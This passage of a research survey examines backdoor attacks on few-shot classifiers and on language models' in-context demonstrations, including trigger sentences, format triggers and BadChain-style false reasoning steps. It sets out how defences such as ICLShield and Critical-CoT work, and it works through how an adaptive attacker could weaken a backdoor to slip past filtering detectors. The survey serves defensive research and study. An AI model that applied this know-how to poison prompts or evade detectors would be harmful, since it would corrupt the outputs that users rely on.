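The proof assumes a single trigger word. An attacker might instead train the model to respond to any one of three words, then put all three in the query. With a fifth of the words hidden at random, all three would be hidden in fewer than one repetition in a hundred, so the prediction would rarely change. Xi and colleagues don't test this case.

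In MDP, the few-shot examples are clean and the model is poisoned, which is the reverse of support-set poisoning. MDP uses these examples as references and never checks them. If an attacker had altered them, the user would still use them to tune the template, set the threshold and measure the distances.

### When the demonstrations are poisoned

Large language models can also learn from examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the query, and the model continues the pattern. The demonstrations are the support set. Users often take them from shared prompt templates or other people's software, so an attacker may be able to poison them.

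*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that such an attack can work with correct labels. Its method, ICLAttack, adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to some of the negative reviews among the demonstrations. When the query is a positive review containing the same sentence, the model usually labels it negative. On film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 94% across five sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, while accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed.

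A second version of the attack changes the format instead of the reviews. It replaces the standard wording around some negative demonstrations and puts the same new wording around the user's query. Its average attack success rate was 96%. The attacker has to control the template, but the user's text doesn't need to contain a trigger.

### Wrong labels and odd phrases

An inspector can start by checking for labels that don't match the text, such as a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech" (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*).

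Software can help find mislabelled demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang and Song, 2024) proposes ways to limit the damage from labelling mistakes. *DETAIL* (2024) ranks demonstrations so that a person can check the most suspicious first. It compares this ranking on four text datasets with leave-one-out, which removes one demonstration at a time and measures the effect. Both studies concern wrong labels, so they provide no evidence about ICLAttack. Measuring each demonstration's influence on clean queries might not expose ICLAttack, because a poisoned negative review probably acts much like any other when the query lacks the trigger.

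The next clue is a phrase that recurs in several demonstrations of one class. A person reading ten short reviews might well notice that three of them end with the same sentence, though recurring phrases can also be harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested five defences that try to make the prompt safe without identifying the poisoned demonstrations. They did not test human readers or a detector of repeated phrases. The table gives the results for the defences, averaged over the five OPT models.

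| Defence | What it does | Sentence trigger, ASR / accuracy (%) | Format trigger, ASR / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 / 92 | 96 / 91 |
| ONION | deletes surprising words | 87 / 88 | 98 / 89 |
| Back-translation | translates the text and translates it back | 94 / 89 | 83 / 90 |
| SCPD | rewrites sentences with a different structure | 68 / 79 | 89 / 89 |
| Defensive examples | adds clean demonstrations | 84 / 92 | 92 / 91 |
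| Unbiased instructions | adds instructions meant to counter bias | 94 / 90 | 94 / 90 |

None of the five defenses made the model safe. ONION looks for individual words that don't fit, but every word in "I watched this 3D movie" is ordinary in a film review. ONION's small average effect comes almost entirely from one model. Translation can change the wording but keep the meaning, and the model may respond to the meaning. Zhao and colleagues list identifying poisoned demonstrations as future work.

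Hiding words may be more promising, because a sentence-triggered attack works only if the query contains the trigger. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in language models, describes UniGuardian, which hides random words in a prompt and flags the prompt if the output changes a lot. If UniGuardian hid the trigger sentence in the query, the model would probably return to the correct answer. A format trigger would be harder to remove, since it may surround every example and the query.

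Poisoned examples may also be detectable from how much weight the model gives to each part of the prompt. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a model answers from documents retrieved by a search program, some of which an attacker has planted. Successful attacks drew disproportionate attention to the planted passages, so a filter could find them. The paper argues that if an attack corrupts only a small part of the input, that part must have an unusually large influence on the answer. This reasoning helps less when several demonstrations carry the same trigger, because each one needs less influence.

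### Adding clean demonstrations

*ICLShield*, by Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), dilutes the poison instead of looking for it. The paper assumes that a model reading poisoned demonstrations learns two rules, the genuine task $\theta_1$ and the backdoor $\theta_2$. Under further simplifying assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{P(\theta_1\mid S)}{P(\theta_2\mid S)}$$

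where $S$ is the set of demonstrations. Each clean demonstration multiplies $R$ by some factor of at least one. Suppose $R$ starts at 1/9, so the limit on the attack's success is 90%, and each clean example doubles it. Six clean examples raise $R$ to about 7.1 and lower the limit to 12%.

ICLShield chooses half of the added examples because they are similar to the suspect demonstrations and half because the model classifies them confidently. On film reviews, it lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 33% for LLaMA-2-7B with no loss of accuracy. On the much larger OPT-66B, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 76%, and accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

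Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but without a defence, ICLAttack's ASR on film reviews was only about 7% on either model. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well ICLShield protects a model on which the attack works. They also suggest that the high rates on OPT may not carry over to stronger models.

ICLShield requires a clean dataset, and examples from that dataset could often replace the suspect ones. The defence makes more sense when someone can add to a prompt but cannot tell which parts to remove, or when there are too few clean examples to replace the suspect ones.

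### A reasoning step that the problem does not need

Attackers have more difficulty keeping labels correct when the model must write out its reasoning. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks suit tasks with a small set of possible labels, such as sentiment analysis. Existing attacks can corrupt longer answers only by altering the example answers themselves, and an inspector can look for those alterations.

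The BadChain attack poisons a worked example by adding a false step to its solution. An appendix to *STAR* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in a model's reasoning, reproduces a similar attack. In its example, a grove has 15 trees, and workers plant more until there are 21. The solution correctly finds that they planted six. The odd phrase "Sesquipedalian symphony" then appears, followed by a step that multiplies six by 2.1 to give a final answer of 12.6 trees. A model that copies the pattern will add the same step to any later problem containing the phrase.

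Asking a model whether its reasoning contradicts its answer may not expose the attack. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) gives an example in which the model correctly counts nine toys, multiplies by five because of the trigger, and answers 45. When asked to look for contradictions, the model finds none, because the answer follows from the steps. The inspector has to check whether the problem called for multiplying by five.

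Critical-CoT trains a model to check its demonstrations for poisoning. The defender takes a worked problem from a public dataset, inserts a trigger and a false step, then puts the same trigger into a second problem. A separate, clean model receives both, along with an instruction to look for suspicious steps and triggers. It points out the false step and solves the second problem correctly. The defender then trains the model that needs protection to give the same response without the instruction. The clean model only helps write the training data, and after training the protected model inspects demonstrations without it.

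In training, the model first imitates the cautious responses, along with ordinary answers to clean problems. It then compares pairs of responses and learns to prefer the one that exposes the false step if the prompt is poisoned, or the one that raises no false alarm if the prompt is clean. About 1,000 training examples were enough for nearly perfect results.

Truong and Le tested three models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice questions. The protected models identified 94% to 99% of the false steps in demonstrations and repeated the false step in fewer than 1% of their answers. Without the defence, models repeated it in more than 80%. The protected models wrongly flagged about 1% of clean prompts, and their accuracy on clean problems fell by at most about two percentage points. A separate language model judged whether each response had identified the false step,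 so the detection rates depend partly on that model's accuracy.

The comparison with other defences used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On school mathematics problems, the false step appeared in 87% of answers with no defence, 65% with ONION and 64% with the check for contradictions. Shuffling the steps and words of the demonstrations reduced this to 2%, but also lowered accuracy on clean problems from 94% to 32%. With Critical-CoT, the false step appeared in 0.4% of answers and accuracy was 92%.

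Reliable detection required both training stages. After the first stage alone, the model wrongly flagged 13% of clean prompts. After the second alone, it pointed out only 24% of the false steps but answered 92% of the attacked problems correctly, about as many as with both stages. A model can evidently learn to ignore a false step without reporting it, in which case the user gets the right answer but no warning about the prompt.

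Critical-CoT also worked across tasks. Models trained on arithmetic and tested on multiple-choice questions, or the reverse, still found 90% to 97% of the false steps. But the attacks used only two kinds of false step, one that multiplies the correct answer by an arbitrary number and one that moves the choice to the next letter. Both are obvious to a reader who looks for them. A wrong unit conversion, or a plausible but false fact, might be much harder to detect.

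*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) gives some reason for that concern. In its experiments, the language model DeepSeek-R1 searched training examples for logical inconsistencies. It flagged 98.6% of one poisoned set, but only 63.8% and 66.8% of two others. The examples were used to train a model's weights, not as demonstrations in a prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for the task.

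Applying Critical-CoT requires access to the model's weights. Truong and Le also describe a version that puts the warnings in the prompt. This version makes every query longer, and an attacker who controls the prompt may be able to disable it. It also caused false alarms, such as treating "For Christmas" in a clean problem as a trigger.

### What replaces a small pixel change

A word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel's brightness can be raised by 3%, so a reader can see the new word. Invisible or look-alike characters are an exception, but software can search for them. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore usually relies on text that looks normal, such as an ordinary sentence, a particular sentence structure or a change of format.

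Published tests cover these disguises unevenly. MDP detected most queries containing ordinary sentences, but Xi and colleagues did not test triggers based on syntax or format. Critical-CoT found 98% of the false steps when the trigger was the natural phrase "In your opinion". But the demonstrations in that test still contained an unnecessary calculation, so the result doesn't show that the method would notice the phrase in a correctly labelled film review. Truong and Le did not test triggers that depend on a text's topic or meaning.

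The test triggers may also not have been new to the model. Truong and Le say that the two triggers in their main tests, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", did not appear in the training data, but they give the same two as examples when describing the training triggers. If the model saw them in training, the main results overstate how well it detects unfamiliar triggers. This objection applies less to the results for "In your opinion", because the paper does not list that phrase among its training examples.

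Sentence structure can work as a trigger, though less reliably than a fixed sentence. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a syntactic trigger had an average ASR of 72%, compared with 94% for the added sentence. A syntactic trigger has no repeated phrase to search for, and nobody appears to have tested a detector of poisoned demonstrations on it. Nobody appears to have tested one on the format trigger either, and the only results for that trigger come from defences that alter the prompt.

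The attack most similar to a hidden-perturbation backdoor is the "no-overlap" attack, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. The poisoned training sentences contain none of the trigger's words, so searching the training data for the trigger phrase doesn't find them, but the trained model still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. This attack changes the model's weights through training. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the demonstrations would have to link the trigger to the attacker's answer just by being in the prompt, and it is unclear whether they could do so without containing the trigger.

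## Would these detectors catch hidden perturbations, even from an attacker who knows them?

Nobody appears to have tested a support-set detector on FLBA or any similar few-shot backdoor, though this is based on only a short search of arXiv and the web in late 2026. Any estimate of how the detectors would perform on these attacks is therefore an inference from tests on other attacks.

*Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* (Yang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) defends few-shot models against a related attack, in which a trigger activates a backdoor hidden in the pretrained network. The method computes a summary of the task from the support set and uses it to guide feature extraction, so that the trigger no longer matches what the backdoor responds to. But it does not check whether the support images are genuine, as a detector would, so if an attacker had altered all 25 images,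 the summary would reflect the alterations.

### Would filtering expose the attack?

Self-similarity and filtering seems the most promising detector. It filters four of a class's five images and measures how much the model's scores for the fifth change. It worked best when the attacker had altered all five images, as FLBA does in every class. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* tested pixel bounds from 3/255 to 12/255, a range that includes FLBA's bound of 8/255.

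FLBA also computes its perturbations with projected gradient descent, the main attack method in those tests. The attacks have different goals, but filters act on pixels, so a filter that removes noise meant to ruin a class may well remove FLBA's noise too. The detector's tests on CAN also used the same kind of encoder as Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-12, and images of similar size (96 pixels, compared with their 84).

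FLBA seems to move the features by a noticeable amount, because it lowers accuracy on clean queries. On ProtoNet, that accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%. ProtoNet does not train on the support set, so the altered images can cause this loss only by moving the prototypes, which must have moved far enough to change the model's answer to at least 8.3% of clean queries.

However, FLBA probably moves features less than an attack that ruins a class. The detector's score depends largely on the square of the shift, so a moderately smaller shift can be much harder to detect.

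In the earlier invented examples, whether the defender catches FLBA depends on how much of its shift the filter removes. Clean photographs scored 0.4, and the threshold was 1.0. FLBA moved the features by one unit, half as far as the attack that ruined the heron class. Suppose FLBA's shift is at right angles to the natural differences among the photographs. If the filter removes the whole shift, it adds 1.0 to the score, and the total of 1.4 is above the threshold. If the filter removes half of the shift, it adds only 0.25, and the defender misses the attack because the total of 0.65 is below the threshold.

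The detector was originally tested on attacks that alter only one class, whereas FLBA alters every class. This difference should matter little for ProtoNet, RelationNet and CAN, because filtering the heron photographs leaves the scores for the other species unchanged.

The extra altered classes could even help the defender, who can test all five. If the test caught 30% of altered classes and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in 83% of fully poisoned tasks:

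$$1-0.7^5\approx 0.83$$

The defender would still need a strict threshold for each class to avoid too many false alarms across the whole task.

The test cannot run on 1-shot tasks, so it cannot detect FLBA attacks there, however large the shift is. FLBA's attack success rate (ASR) on those tasks was 77.1%. The test is also untested on Baseline++ and MAML, where FLBA was much more effective than on ProtoNet and where altered images in other classes could affect the result.

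In 5-shot ProtoNet tasks, the filtering test would probably detect FLBA more often than chance, but less reliably than it detected the attacks it was originally tested on. Testing this would be fairly simple, since both lines of work used 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks.

### What the other detectors would have to work with

Outlier tests need most of a class's images to be clean, but FLBA perturbs every image in the target class. It moves each image's features towards those the same image would have with the trigger attached. If the trigger gives all images roughly the same features, moving five images towards those features also brings them closer together, so the target class may look even more uniform than a clean one.

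An attacker who altered only one or two images per class would leave most images in each class clean and plant a weaker backdoor, but the small-sample limits described earlier would still apply.

Label checks have even less to find, because every label is correct and each image's features stay near those of its own class.

SAGE compares suspect images with verified clean and poisoned ones, so it doesn't need most of the suspects to be clean. Its weakness may be its separate feature extractor. FLBA designs its perturbations for the victim's encoder, and when Liu and colleagues used the altered images with a different encoder, the attack's success rate fell to chance level. SAGE's extractor might therefore produce ordinary features for these images too.

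Han and colleagues' results suggest that designing a perturbation for one encoder doesn't always hide it from another. Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope also tailor their perturbations to the victim's pretrained encoder, but SAGE detected nearly all of the perturbed images on CIFAR-10 using an extractor trained on a different dataset.

The verified poisoned images would also have to resemble the unverified ones. In each of those trials, all the poisoned images came from one class. FLBA alters images of all five classes and moves the target class differently from the rest. A verified poisoned image of a heron might therefore be of little help in detecting a poisoned image of a stork, and the defender might need verified examples from several classes.

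The table compares these detectors with a detector trained on artificially perturbed photographs, like SABRE-FL's. The third column contains inferences, and the fourth contains measured results on other attacks.

| Detector | Signal it uses | Does FLBA leave this signal? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity and filtering | scores change when the defender filters part of a class | probably, but perhaps too weakly; no use in 1-shot tasks | with the autoencoder, AUROC of 0.942 to 0.999 on strong attacks that ruin one class |
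| Outlier tests | a few images differ from the rest of their class | probably not when every image is altered | Spectral Signatures found no hidden-trigger images in eight of ten class pairs |
| Label checks | an image's neighbours have a different label | probably not | deep k-NN found 19 to 219 of 500 triggerless poisoned images |
| SAGE | similarity to confirmed poisoned images | possibly, if the confirmed images are representative | at least 480 of 500 triggerless poisoned images found; ASR of 13% to 46% left on four backdoors |
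| Detector trained on artificial noise | traces of noise in an image's features | possibly, if the training noise is similar | over 90% of feature vectors classified correctly on a different attack |

The results for Spectral Signatures, deep k-NN and SAGE all come from datasets with hundreds or thousands of images per class, not five.

### When the attacker knows the detector

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker in the tests of self-similarity and filtering knew the classifier's weights but did not try to evade the detector. The reported AUROCs therefore measure how well the detector detects attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

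Earlier detectors have often done badly against adaptive attacks. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested feature squeezing, the source of the median filter and bit reduction used in the self-similarity tests. They found that attackers who knew about the defence could still fool the model with small changes to its inputs. The self-similarity test may be vulnerable too, but this result doesn't prove it, because those attacks altered queries and the test applies the filters differently.

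Outlier filters can also fail against attackers who plan for them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poisoned training data to pass several common filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. The same filters stopped older attacks that did not take them into account. The more recent Checkerboard attack also regained much of its strength after its designers adapted it to blurring.

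Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 defence papers they surveyed consider an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. They write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. The count may also overstate how rigorously defences are tested, because a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without testing a strong one.

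The survey also found that most evaluations use visible triggers and wrong labels, and that the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers report how well the attacks they test are hidden.

Abad and colleagues recommend testing attacks that hide in different places, because an attack can be inconspicuous in one place and obvious in another. WaNet's slight warping is hard to see in an image but stands out in the image's features. Adap-Blend changes the image more visibly but leaves its features looking ordinary. FLBA's support images are designed to look ordinary, but nobody has reported how unusual their features are.

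Results also often fail to carry over from one dataset to another. Over 73% of the surveyed defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, Meta-Sift kept ASR below 1% on ImageNet with an average accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, with its default settings, it reduced accuracy to about 9–13%. A detector that works on miniImageNet could likewise perform poorly on medical scans or plant photographs.

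A single run can also be misleading because results vary randomly. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times against each defence, the attack success rate fluctuated considerably for more than half of the defences.

Abad and colleagues mention tests against adaptive attacks in their introduction, but their main experiments use five standard attacks, none designed to defeat a particular defence. These experiments therefore do not fill the gap in adaptive testing. One of the five attacks, the clean-label attack Narcissus, still evaded three methods for detecting backdoored models, although those methods could detect successful BadNets attacks.

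By these standards, the evaluation of self-similarity and filtering is fairly varied, and it shows how the score behaves on clean support sets, which many papers neglect. But it doesn't include backdoors or an adaptive attacker.

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on SAGE but don't test any. They point out that an attacker without the extractor's weights cannot calculate the similarities SAGE uses, and that even an attacker with the weights doesn't know which images the expert will verify. An attacker could still make the poisoned images more varied, so that the verified ones reveal less about the rest. Han and colleagues expect this to make each poisoned image less effective, but the size of the effect is unknown.

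Secrecy might also help the filtering test, because a defender could train an autoencoder and keep its weights private. An attacker might respond by preparing for several likely filters, just as preparing for several encoders helped FLBA against an unfamiliar encoder. A standard median filter is easier to guess because it has only a few likely versions.

### Hiding better makes the backdoor weaker

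As described earlier, an attacker who fears detection can keep the altered images' features closer to the originals, at the cost of a weaker backdoor. FLBA controls the compromise with two weights. For an image of the target class, it minimises

$$d(h,p)+\lambda_1\,d(h,x)$$

where $x$ is the original image's feature vector, $p$ is the vector with the trigger attached, and $h$ is the vector after the hidden perturbation. The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A larger $\lambda_1$ keeps $h$ closer to $x$. A second weight, $\lambda_2$, does the same for the other classes, whose features FLBA pushes away from $p$.

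Liu and colleagues varied one weight at a time on Baseline++. The table gives ASR and benign accuracy (BA).

| Value of the weight being varied | Varying λ₁ with λ₂ = 1.5, ASR / BA (%) | Varying λ₂ with λ₁ = 2.0, ASR / BA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.4 / 63.1 | 92.8 / 63.1 |
| 1.2 | 93.4 / 63.8 | 91.2 / 64.1 |
| 1.5 | 92.7 / 64.2 | 89.1 / 65.5 |
| 2.0 | 89.1 / 65.5 | 85.9 / 66.2 |
| 2.5 | 84.8 / 65.6 | 82.1 / 67.1 |

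The paper gives 1.5 as the initial value of both weights, but its main Baseline++ results match the row with $\lambda_1=2.0$ and $\lambda_2=1.5$. The main experiment probably used those values, which would explain the small inconsistency between the two sets of results.

Raising $\lambda_1$ from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered ASR by less than ten points and slightly improved accuracy on clean queries. Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved or whether the attack became harder to detect. A rough calculation suggests that the attacker could benefit greatly.

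Suppose the trigger turns an image's feature vector through a right angle, and the pixel bound still lets the attacker reach any direction in between. The vector that minimises FLBA's formula then makes an angle $\varphi$ with the original, where

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

The angle is 45° with $\lambda_1=1.0$ and about 22° with $\lambda_1=2.5$. If all feature vectors have the same length, this change reduces the squared distance between the altered and original vectors by about three quarters.

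A loss of this size could severely weaken a detector that depends on the squared shift. Suppose the scores of poisoned and clean classes are normally distributed with equal spread, and their averages are four standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then about 0.998, and the detector catches 99% of poisoned classes at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the squared shift, it becomes about one standard deviation. The AUROC then falls to about 0.76, and the detector catches only about a quarter of poisoned classes at the same false-alarm rate.

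In this example, giving up ten points of ASR lets the attacker avoid about three quarters of the detections. The calculation is only illustrative, because the pixel bound may already keep the attacker from turning the features by as much as 45°, and a larger weight would then reduce the shift by less. Also, the ASR figures come from Baseline++, while the published filtering-test results come from other classifiers.

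An attacker who can submit several triggered queries may accept a weaker backdoor if only one query needs to work. If ASR is 50% and the attempts are independent, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. An attacker with only one attempt has more reason to risk detection for a higher ASR. Attackers also have less room to weaken the backdoor on ProtoNet, where FLBA's ASR was only 60.1% to begin with.

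The attacker could also shift the support set less and compensate with a stronger trigger, such as a larger patch. But the largest patch Liu and colleagues tested covers almost 10% of the image, so this evasion is riskier against a defender who checks queries as well as support images.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, but it considers a different attacker. In its setting, a user pays someone else to train a model, and the malicious trainer controls the training process and can choose the finished model's weights.

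One of their results covers a user who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish this model from the original.

Another result covers users who can also inspect the weights and training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training begins with random numbers. A dishonest trainer instead chooses numbers that only look random. Telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

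FLBA's attacker has much less control, because the user runs the adaptation and the attacker can influence it only through the support images. A defender can examine those images for perturbations, whereas the trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof can leave the training data untouched. The proof therefore does not show that FLBA's perturbations are undetectable.

It also does not guarantee that a practical detector can find them. The proof is more relevant to users who download an encoder from a provider they cannot trust, because the provider controls its training. Even for them, the result for users who can see the weights does not automatically extend to the deep image encoders used in few-shot learning.
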